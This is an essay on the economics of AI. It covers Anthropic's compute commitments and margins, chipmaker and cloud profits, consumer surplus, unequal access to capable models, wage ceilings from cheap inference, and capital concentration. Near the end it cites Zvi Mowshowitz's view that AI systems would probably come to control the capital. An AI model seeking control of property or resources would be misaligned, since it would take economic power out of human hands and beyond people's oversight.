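About $214 billion of the $895 billion is uncertain, because it depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can borrow enough to build its data centre, or belongs to contracts that one side has the right to end. That leaves about $682 billion.

The payments also stretch over almost 20 years. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It expects another $381 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would then need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times the third-quarter rate.

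Most of Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Usage charges bring in about 79 percent of its revenue, and at the end of September customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic is in the position of the developer in the invented market that agreed to pay $3 a unit without knowing what AI work would sell for. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. It also has a large cash reserve, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

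Some of Anthropic's reserve came from its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement from March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more on certain conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for using Amazon's computers. When Anthropic spends that money on the two companies' computing power, it counts as AI revenue for their clouds, even though users have not yet paid for that computing.

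Anthropic is also trying to keep more of the money it now pays cloud providers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies run. It has built software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to turn down a supplier that charges too much. The leases and the software both give it a better bargaining position once the shortage eases.

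### Profits at OpenAI, the chipmakers and the clouds

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its finances are known mainly from leaks. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a billion more than Anthropic's. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would be more than twice its revenue for the year if revenue continued at the first-quarter rate.

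Sales have grown a lot since then. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue at about $100 billion a year. Sacra estimated Anthropic's share at $65 billion, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI. Both estimates project an annual rate from recent sales, so they are less reliable than audited revenue.

The suppliers earn far more. The Nvidia and Alphabet figures below come from Fortune (2026), and the others from the companies' own annual results.

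| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $120.1 billion (net) | 56% |
| TSMC | 2025 | $122 billion | $55 billion (net) | 45% |
| SK Hynix | 2025 | 97 trillion won | 47 trillion won (operating) | 49% |
| Amazon's cloud | 2025 | $129 billion | $46 billion (operating) | 35% |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $403 billion | $132 billion (net) | 33% |
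| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | −$1.3 billion (operating) | −4% |

The profits in the last column are only roughly comparable, because net profit is after interest and tax and operating profit is before them. The figures also cover different periods, and most of the suppliers' figures predate the rapid growth of 2026. Only part of each company's profit comes from AI. Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising, and TSMC also makes chips for phones.

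Nvidia's profit for one year was greater than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, so users' payments to developers could not have covered it. Most of that profit came from cloud companies, which bought chips with borrowed money and income from their other businesses, and from investors who expect AI to earn much more later. If AI earns less than expected, the clouds, developers and lenders will bear the loss, because the chipmakers will already have been paid.

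### Did profit move from hardware to developers?

In May 2026, SemiAnalysis argued in *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) that hardware companies had captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, but that developers were now capturing it. It estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 percent to more than 70 percent within months.

They attribute this to tokens becoming much cheaper to produce while the best models kept their value. The most efficient setup of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the H100 and cost about 70 percent more to own, so the cost per token fell by about 90 percent. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, but its costs fell faster. For example, if the price of a million tokens falls from $15 to $5 and the cost of producing them falls from $9.30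 to $1.50, the margin rises from 38 to 70 percent.

Nishball and colleagues say Nvidia and TSMC could have taken more of this gain but barely raised their prices, and they call TSMC's restraint a strategic error. TSMC resembles the chip owner in the invented market who charges $2 when developers would pay $4.

Other suppliers did raise prices. Memory cost about six times as much as a year earlier, and the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 40 percent since October 2025. Nvidia can also profit from expensive memory, because it resells memory inside its systems. If it pays $10 for a gigabyte and wants a 75 percent gross margin, it charges $40. At a 60 percent margin, which Nishball and colleagues consider reasonable for its next system, it charges $25.

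They gave two reasons why competition would not erode developers' profits. Customers were willing to pay extra for the best model, and no developer had enough chips to take all of its rivals' customers. The second reason is the shortage case described earlier, in which nobody gains by cutting prices.

Developers did cut prices, though. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) describes a price war in which the cheapest models sold for less than they cost to run, with lenders covering the difference. That is an investment analyst's estimate, since outsiders cannot see most developers' costs. Ramp's data on business spending also show that the average token price fell 41 percent between March and September.

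The direct loss to Anthropic was small. The company estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. The estimate excludes customers who switched to a cheaper rival. Anthropic's margin on serving customers also seems to have stayed high. R&D World reports a later SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 85 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, close to the 85 percent that follows from the company's accounts for the first half of the year.

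Higher compute costs hurt Anthropic more than price cuts did. Its compute costs rose by $4.3 billion in the third quarter, while it lost $600 million to price cuts. The premium on short-term compute shows that chip owners gained at developers' expense, as one would expect when developers compete for scarce chips. Some of the rise in compute costs doesn't show this, because it was probably for research.

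In July, Brookhart and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, but without the donation charges it would have made about $1.4 billion. So SemiAnalysis was right that selling access to the best models had become very profitable, but its claim that developers were capturing all the value was much too strong, given what the chipmakers earned.

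### What application companies keep

Application companies pay by the token but often charge a fixed subscription, so their profit depends on how much customers use the product. Suppose a subscription costs $40 a month, a typical customer uses $15 of tokens and a heavy user $100. If one customer in ten is a heavy user, the average cost is $23.50 and the gross margin is 41 percent. If one in five is a heavy user, the margin falls to 20 percent.

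Actual margins vary about as widely. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor in AI start-ups, found in *The State of AI 2025* that the fastest-growing ones had gross margins of about 25 percent, while a group that grew more steadily had about 60 percent. Conventional software companies often have margins of 70 to 80 percent.

Falling token prices help application companies only if they don't have to pass the savings on to customers. These companies compete with one another and, increasingly, with the developers that supply their models. When Anthropic launched a product for lawyers that could review contracts, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. An application company can also cut its costs by building on an open-weight model, as Cursor did. Its strongest protection is usually something a model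 developer lacks, such as a customer's records or a place in the customer's daily work.

### What users keep

Consumer surplus does not appear in any company's accounts, so economists have to estimate it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Users' average answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. The leading sellers' revenue from generative AI in 2024 was roughly $7 billion, so on these figures users received more than 90 percent of the surplus and revenue combined.

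The true share may be lower, because people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The estimate also describes 2024, when most people used free chatbots, and it leaves out the business customers that now provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

The best evidence of what businesses gain from using AI comes from productivity studies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. If an employee costs $20 an hour, the extra output is worth about $3, so an employer that paid 50 cents an hour for the assistant would keep $2.50. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found a much smaller effect in Denmark, where chatbot users across 11 occupations saved about 3 percent of their working time. Both studies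 used data from before AI agents were common.

Agents can bring larger gains, but these are easy to overstate, because the cost of doing the work by hand measures the benefit only when the company would have paid it. GitHub spent about $120,000 on AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent. Suppose the job would otherwise have taken five engineers a year, at a cost of $1.2 million. If GitHub would have paid that, it gained more than $1 million, less the pay of the people who supervised the work. But if the new software was worth only $300,000 to GitHub, it would not have hired the five engineers, and it gained at most $180,000.

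SemiAnalysis's spending on tokens had reached about 30 percent of what it paid its staff. Nishball and colleagues write that agents did some work that analysts used to do and some that had not been possible before, and that AI helped the firm take customers from its competitors. SemiAnalysis's gain is therefore partly its competitors' loss, so adding up the gains that each company reports from AI would overstate the total benefit. Once competitors use the same tools, more of the benefit should go to customers through lower prices or better research.

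Revenue is a poor substitute for these estimates. In the invented market, revenue was highest ($412.50) when a single developer left users with the least, and lowest ($150) when users gained the most. A fall in AI companies' sales could therefore mean that customers had lost interest, or that competition was giving them the same work for less money. Telling which requires knowing how much work customers bought and what it was worth to them. Sales figures also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own chips and people who pay nothing, who probably include most of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

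Adding together the revenue of each layer counts some of the same money more than once. If a law firm pays $100 for an application, the application company pays a developer $50 and the developer pays a cloud $25, their combined revenue is $175, although the customer paid only $100. Each company adds its revenue minus what it pays its suppliers, which is $50 for the application company, $25 for the developer and $25 for the cloud. This division leaves out the law firm's own gain, which could be a few dollars or several thousand.

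## Who can afford the most capable AI

Even if users as a group keep most of the value of AI, the gains could go mainly to the richest of them. When a task costs $1,000 in computing power, a large law firm can pay for it routinely, but most people can't. A tenant facing eviction might need good legal advice more than any of the firm's clients, but AI developers sell to whoever can pay. If the best AI is always expensive to run, it could remain a privilege of rich people, firms and countries.

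### How long the wait would be

The usual reply is that any given ability soon gets cheaper, so people with less money get it later. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, the cost of reaching a particular score fell from thousands of dollars per puzzle in December 2024 to almost nothing by July 2026.

If the cost of a task falls by a factor of *f* each year, a task that costs *C* today comes within a budget of *B* after

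log(*C* / *B*) / log *f*

years. For someone who can spend $1 on a task, the wait is:

| Yearly fall in cost | Task costs $10 today | $100 today | $1,000 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |

If costs fall five- to tenfold per year, as Epoch AI estimates, the wait for the $1,000 task would be 3 to 4.3 years. At those rates, the wait depends only on the ratio of cost to budget, so a person with a tenth of a firm's budget is 1 to 1.4 years behind the firm, whatever the task's initial cost.

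Newer models can also cost less than older ones. Anthropic charged 20 percent less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for the previous version, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

A delay can still do serious harm. A patient whose illness an AI could identify today may gain nothing from a cheap diagnosis in three years. A company that gets an ability early can also win customers and may keep them after its competitors catch up.

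### When the other side has better AI

The reply works best when people need AI to meet a fixed standard. Once a model can translate a contract correctly, it doesn't matter to the customer that someone else has a better one. But in a lawsuit, a stock trade, a cyberattack or a bid for a government contract, the result depends on how each side's AI compares with the other's. Both sides' AI can improve every year without improving the poorer side's chances.

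The gap between people who can afford the most capable AI and those who can't could be large. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks the best models can complete grows roughly tenfold a year, so someone using models a year behind the best can only delegate tasks about a tenth as long.

Cheaper AI might not help the poorer side. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the AI work done on the case. One can afford only $10,000. The other does best by spending $90,000, which gives it a 90 percent chance of winning. Beyond that point, an extra dollar raises its expected winnings by less than a dollar. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, both sides get ten times as much work for the same money, and their chances of winning don't change.

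Real cases also depend on facts and law, and extra work eventually stops helping. Once both sides have found every relevant precedent, another million tokens of searching won't change much. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI agents in general in *Agentic Inequality*, suggesting that a "good-enough tier" may serve most purposes where the benefits of better models taper off. How unfair a contest becomes therefore depends on how soon the benefits taper off.

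The first trader to react to news may take most of the profit, so speed alone can be decisive. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. A trader might gladly pay that, but someone drafting a letter would save only a few seconds.

In computer security, an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix as many as possible. A bank can pay to have the newest model search its software for flaws, but a small hospital may have to rely on an older model, even if its attackers can afford a newer one.

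### Experiments with unequal agents

Some of the best evidence on what happens when people use AI models of unequal capability comes from bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents found trading partners and haggled without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best.

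Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were large, since the median item sold for $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who don't know they are getting worse deals have little reason to pay for a better agent. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

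The sample was small, the participants were colleagues, and the gap between the two models was wide. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel with books, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But that market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes, and money alone doesn't solve that problem.

*The Automated but Risky Game* found a smaller effect in simulated consumer purchases. When a buyer had a weaker model than the seller, the buyer paid roughly 2 percent more than when both had strong models. That would be about $600 on a $30,000 car.

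Bargaining can also create value for both sides, for example by finding a trade that neither had thought of. In the trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), letting people delegate to an AI agent raised the total gains. Accepted trades improved even when a person had proposed them without AI. Players still preferred an AI adviser, which left the decisions to them and brought no such improvement. The gains from delegation suggest that a person with a weak agent, or none, might get a smaller share of a larger gain and still end up better off.

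### Subscriptions and usage limits

Developers ration AI with limits as well as prices. Free users typically get fewer queries and less capable models than subscribers, who also have limits.

Within those limits, subscriptions can be extremely cheap. SemiAnalysis ran long programming tasks on several plans until it reached their weekly caps. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, June 2026) reported that a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan allowed up to $14,000 of use at list prices. Anthropic's $200 plan allowed about $8,000, according to TechSpot. People had previously assumed that the maximum for such plans was around $2,000.

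These figures overstate the subsidy, because Anthropic spent only about 15 percent of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the same share applied to list prices, $8,000 of use would cost the company about $1,200, and it would break even on a customer who used a sixth of the allowance. Customers who use less than that help pay for the programmers who use the full allowance.

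Subscriptions let many people in rich countries afford to use AI intensively. Using Anthropic's plan to the full for a year costs $2,400, compared with $96,000 at list prices. That is still more than the average person in the poorest countries earns in a year, and a developer that runs short of chips can lower the usage caps on its subscriptions.

Some organisations pay by the token instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card* for these customers explains that harder reasoning has the same price per token but can cost more because it can use more tokens. Paying more does not give access to every model in every product, though. The card lists GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI's Work and Codex products but not for ordinary chat, and restricts two versions of an older model to selected enterprise plans.

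### Limits set for safety

Some restrictions on who can use a model have little to do with cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and cost the same, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply and pass vetting, which a rich company can't avoid by paying more.

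Safety was also Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview from general release in April. In June, the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. More chips would not have lifted either restriction, because neither was caused by a shortage of computing.

Safety limits can still favour large organisations. A bank probably has lawyers and security staff who can handle an application for access, while a small charity may not. Organisations that get a model early can also use it to fix their own software before similar models reach attackers. A restricted release also uses fewer chips than a public one, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much of a developer's caution is about safety.

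### Developers as their own best customers

AI developers' own employees have some of the most generous access. Some OpenAI researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson.

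An AI developer that uses its own model pays only what the tokens cost to produce, and it can use a new model before anyone else. But during a chip shortage, it also gives up the sales it could have made with the same computing power.

Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Money doesn't easily remove this limit. Staff built tools to keep track of the agents, but someone still has to decide what the agents should do and whether the results are any good.

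Running costs affect what Sharp and colleagues call the "quantity" side of inequality, the number of agents a person or organisation can run. They compare running many agents to directing a workforce, and note that very similar agents tend to duplicate one another's work. A rich individual with 1,000 agents might soon run out of useful tasks for them, while a company with 10,000 employees to direct its agents would have less trouble. High running costs may therefore widen the gap between organisations and individuals more than the gap between rich and middle-income people.

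### Who uses AI

Use of AI differs widely between countries. Anthropic measures this by dividing a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country where the two shares are equal scores 1. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

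National totals can hide uneven use within a country. According to Anthropic's *India brief*, India accounted for 5.8 percent of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but adoption was concentrated in part of the population.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that income per person still explained much of the difference in AI use per person between countries. It found no sign that countries were converging, while American states were on course to reach equal use per person in two to five years.

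Claude has a free version, so the subscription price can't fully explain why people in poorer countries use it less. They are also less likely to have a computer, a reliable connection or a job in which AI is useful. Within the United States too, people use Claude more in states with more computer and mathematical workers. Claude may be unusual because programmers make up so much of its market. ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, which Sharp and colleagues link to an interface that requires only ordinary language.

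The evidence about personal income is less direct. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) matches work conversations in the company's chat and Cowork products to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. The kind of output people wanted accounted for nearly half of this pattern, since an app takes far more tokens than a short explanation.

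The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. Conversations are also classified by task, so a low-paid worker who asks for help with a marketing plan counts as a marketing manager. The results show that valuable work tends to use more computing power, but not that poorer people can't afford it.

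Access to the strongest models may be more uneven than access to AI in general. Opus models served 54 percent of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but only 10 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork. But use is spreading to other kinds of work. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 percent of traffic on Claude's website in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026, and the newer uses tended to be lower-wage tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower-wage tasks*.

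Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. In the European Union's official survey for 2024, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 11 percent of those with 10 to 49. This probably exaggerates the difference for a typical employee, because a large firm counts as a user if a single department uses AI. The survey also predates the spread of agents, which could help small firms more by doing work they would otherwise have to hire specialists for. Sharp and colleagues think cheap agents could help start-ups compete, but large firms could also use their data and their greater number of agents to pull further ahead.

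### Where the data centres are

The computers that run AI are even more unevenly spread than its users. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and Africa and South America had very few.

For most tasks, users don't need to be near the data centre. A student in Lagos can use a model running in Ireland, and the extra fraction of a second is trivial next to the time the model takes to write its answer. But a country without its own data centres depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Its businesses may also have to pay in dollars, so AI becomes more expensive for them whenever their currency falls. If chips are scarce, they have to outbid customers in richer countries for computing power.

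### How much of a floor free access provides

Free services give many people some access to AI, but developers decide how good that access is and can reduce it at any time. Open-weight models offer more secure access, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) scores models on how hard it is to exclude people from using them, based on licences, prices and free versions. Alibaba's Qwen scored 1.00 and Meta's Llama 0.75, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each scored 0.30. The data cover 2022 to 2024, and the ranking partly follows from how the paper defines openness.

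The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones on general tests, compared with the several-year waits in the table. But Sharp and colleagues point out that once the weights are free, computing power and engineering skill become the scarce inputs, and that richer users have more of both. Users without these can rent the model from a hosting company, at a price that competition keeps low. Open weights therefore make good AI cheap to use in small amounts, but they don't make it cheap to run thousands of agents.

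Free models may soon be good enough for almost everyone on tasks with a fixed standard, such as filling in a tax form. They help less in a contest, because the richer side can also pay for a better model.

Several proposals address contests directly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses giving everyone a baseline agent, and certifying agents so that people can choose to deal only with agents about as capable as their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions that would divide scarce resources fairly among agents. An auction in ordinary money would favour the rich, so a fair one would probably have to give each person's agent a similar budget.

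A baseline might achieve less than its sponsors hope, because a richer opponent can respond by spending more. Suppose a public service raises the poorer company's budget in the invented lawsuit from $10,000 to $100,000. The richer company's best response would be to raise its own spending from $90,000 to about $216,000, and the poorer company's chance of winning would rise from 10 percent to only 32 percent. Limiting both companies to $10,000 would make their chances even, but a court might have trouble checking how much AI each had used.

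## Whether income from AI goes to the owners of computing power

Free access to good AI would not replace a lost salary. A translator could have the world's best model on her phone and still lose her clients to it. The money they used to pay her would then go to the model's developer and the owners of its chips. She may be better off as a worker if AI stays expensive, even though high running costs are bad for her as a user.

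### A ceiling on wages

Suppose AI can do an hour of the translator's work for $50. If the results are equally good, she can't charge much more than $50 an hour, because her clients would switch to AI. If AI costs $5 instead, she can earn at most about $5 an hour. This limit doesn't affect people who already earn less than AI would cost, or whose work AI can't do.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy with AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do all useful work with computing power, however much it takes. An hour's wage then can't exceed

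chip-hours needed to do the same work × price of a chip-hour.

Expensive inference therefore has two effects: it pays the owners of scarce chips, and it protects wages. But the two don't always go together. Suppose a chip costs its owner $0.50 an hour to buy and run:

| | Chip-hours per hour of work | Price of a chip-hour | Wage ceiling | Owner's gain per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | 10 | $5.00 | $50 | $4.50 |
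| Plentiful chips | 10 | $0.50 | $5 | $0 |
| Scarce chips, better software | 1 | $5.00 | $5 | $4.50 |

In the last row, workers have lost their protection while chip owners still collect their scarcity rent. Events moved roughly in this direction in 2026. Chip rents rose, but the cost of a given ability kept falling, mostly because models needed fewer calculations. If that cost falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a $50 ceiling would drop to between $5 and $10 after one year.

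### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Automation can also raise wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which every product requires many small tasks, and too little of any one task holds back the rest. Machines do the simpler tasks first, which frees people to do more of the others.

In an extreme version of the model, making a product worth $100 takes ten tasks, and each task takes one hour of a worker's or a machine's time. There are 100 workers.

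| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Products per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | $10 | 100% |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | $20 | 100% |
| 6 | 200 | 25 | $25 | 100% |
| 7 | 200 | 30 | $10 | 33% |
| 7 | 300 | 33 | $33 | 100% |
| 10 | 300 | 40 | $10 | 25% |
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | $10 | 1% |

When machines can do six tasks, the workers can finish 25 products an hour. That uses only 150 machines, so there are spare machines and their owners can't charge for them. When machines can do seven tasks, the workers could finish 33 products, but there aren't enough machines. Some workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, and the competition lowers everyone's wage to what a machine earns. Another 100 machines would make workers scarce again and raise the wage to $33. Once machines can do all ten tasks, adding more machines doesn't raise wages.

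Workers get all the income in some rows only because this example is so rigid. In Korinek and Suh's model, some income always goes to machines. But as in the example, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can fall even without full automation if automation moves too fast.

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation. In the first, some tasks are always too complex for machines and automation continues at its historical pace, so wages rise forever. In the second and third, AI can do every task within 20 years or within five, and output grows up to ten times faster but wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work before the pace slows, and wages collapse but recover once investment catches up.

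Restrepo is more optimistic. He expects total wages to be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up their own economy without AI and earn what they used to. But he starts from an economy with no computing power at all. In the table, too, wages never fall below the $10 that workers earned when machines were useless, yet a worker who had reached $25 or $33 would lose most of her pay. Restrepo's argument also fails if the AI economy outbids workers for land or energy.

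The cost of inference affects how suddenly automation lowers some workers' wages. If AI could do a job but the chips are too expensive, companies automate gradually as computing power grows, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise throughout. But if chips are plentiful and only a better algorithm is needed, its discovery can cut the wages of a whole profession at once.

A gradual change may be harder to deal with politically. The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a conversation with Patel in June 2026 that American telephone companies took about 20 years to replace their operators. Many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs. Imas thinks governments respond quickly to a sudden rise in unemployment but may do little about a slow one.

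Restrepo expects the labour share to fall towards zero, even if wages hold up, because computing power can keep growing much faster than the population. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have about 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all the computers. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales have recently, computers would catch up in about 12 to 17 years. The labour share could then be at most about half. The estimate assumes that AI needs as many calculations as a brain to do the same work, and nobody knows whether it does.

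### What stays scarce when computing is cheap

Chip owners may not keep their advantage either. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then about the same as other capital once investors have built enough of it, which could take a long time. By then the wage ceiling would also be low. The income that chip owners lose would go partly to customers, through lower prices, and partly to the owners of whatever is still scarce.

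Some of the income from AI could go to the owners of energy supplies. Suppose an hour's worth of AI work costs $5, including $1 of electricity. If data centres use so much power that the price of electricity rises tenfold, the cost becomes $14, and the extra $9 goes to the owners of power stations and fuel. The most an employer would pay a person for the same work also rises to $14, but workers pay more for their own electricity and for goods that take energy to make. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of natural resources makes the outlook for wages worse, and the economy eventually stagnates.

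It could be a long time before most of the world's income goes to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), put their share at only about 5 percent. They expect it to approach 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels ever cover the planet, but see few signs of a rise so far.

### Would a few people end up owning nearly everything?

In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth would become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes prevented it, because rich people save more of their income than others do and get better returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As rich people bought more machines, there were fewer workers for each one, so the return on machines fell and wages rose.

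If robots can run the machines, this correction stops working. If one of two equally rich families earns 12 percent a year and reinvests all of it, while the other earns 10 percent and spends half of that, the first will be about 25 times as rich as the second after 50 years. A family without a fortune couldn't catch up by working, nor could a poor country by offering cheap labour.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. It would probably be more unequal, because much of what poorer Americans own is housing, which would gain little from automation. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is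 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would approach 100 percent, because that would require new machines to stay worth buying however many there already are. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, the machines must earn 33 percent a year forever. Shortages of land, energy or new uses could push the return below that, and capital's share might then stop at 70 or 80 percent.

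That objection is serious for the forecast of zero but weaker for the forecast of inequality. Most people would still find it hard to live on wages if capital received 80 percent of income. A return of 33 percent is also possible for machines that can build more machines, since a robot factory that could copy itself in a year would earn about 100 percent.

Other critics question whether today's owners would keep their property. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks that if AI could do everything better than people, AI systems would probably come to control the capital. He also doubts that property rights would survive such a large change. He is less troubled by inequality itself, as long as everyone has plenty, but accepts that great wealth can buy political power.

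### Work that people want from people

People have feared for about 200 years that machines would take away workers' income. Krugman describes how David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind during the Industrial Revolution and concluded that machinery could lower wages even while raising output. Ricardo did not foresee how many new jobs would appear as machines made goods cheaper and people spent more on services. Imas notes that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs in 2026 was the highest since 2000.

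In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects something similar from AI. He thinks richer customers will spend more in a "relational sector", where part of the value comes from knowing that a person did the work. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Imas thinks labour's share of income may well fall, but not to zero.

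In one of Imas's experiments, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an AI-generated one. This suggests that people value human work partly because it is hard to reproduce, but it doesn't show that they would spend half their income on such work.

Trammell shows in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) that even a mild taste for human performers could push the labour share towards 100 percent. If machines supply so much food, clothing and transport that having more is worth almost nothing to people, they will spend their extra money on concerts.

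But he doubts this will happen, for several reasons. People may never run out of machine-made products to buy, because new ones keep appearing. He told Patel that a medieval Mongolian might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend everything else on singers. Human services also take up the customer's time, which might be better spent on machine-made entertainment. Military rivalry could absorb ever more computing power if the side that spent the most almost always won. Some people would also rather own more capital than enjoy more services, and since they save the most, they may eventually own most of the wealth.

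Today's figures are inconclusive. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of American GDP, so performers alone would have to earn a vastly larger share. Imas's wider category is much bigger, but nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human teacher or nurse when a machine does the job equally well. He told Patel that economists need to collect this kind of data.

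### A few large firms in each industry

Owners of ordinary businesses could also gain at workers' expense. Companies have usually become harder to manage as they grew, because they needed more staff and more managers to coordinate them. AI could remove much of this difficulty. A hospital chain or delivery company with good data and a well-known name could expand with few new employees, and one to three firms might dominate each industry. Smaller rivals could use the same models but would lack the customers, equipment and experience of running AI at scale.

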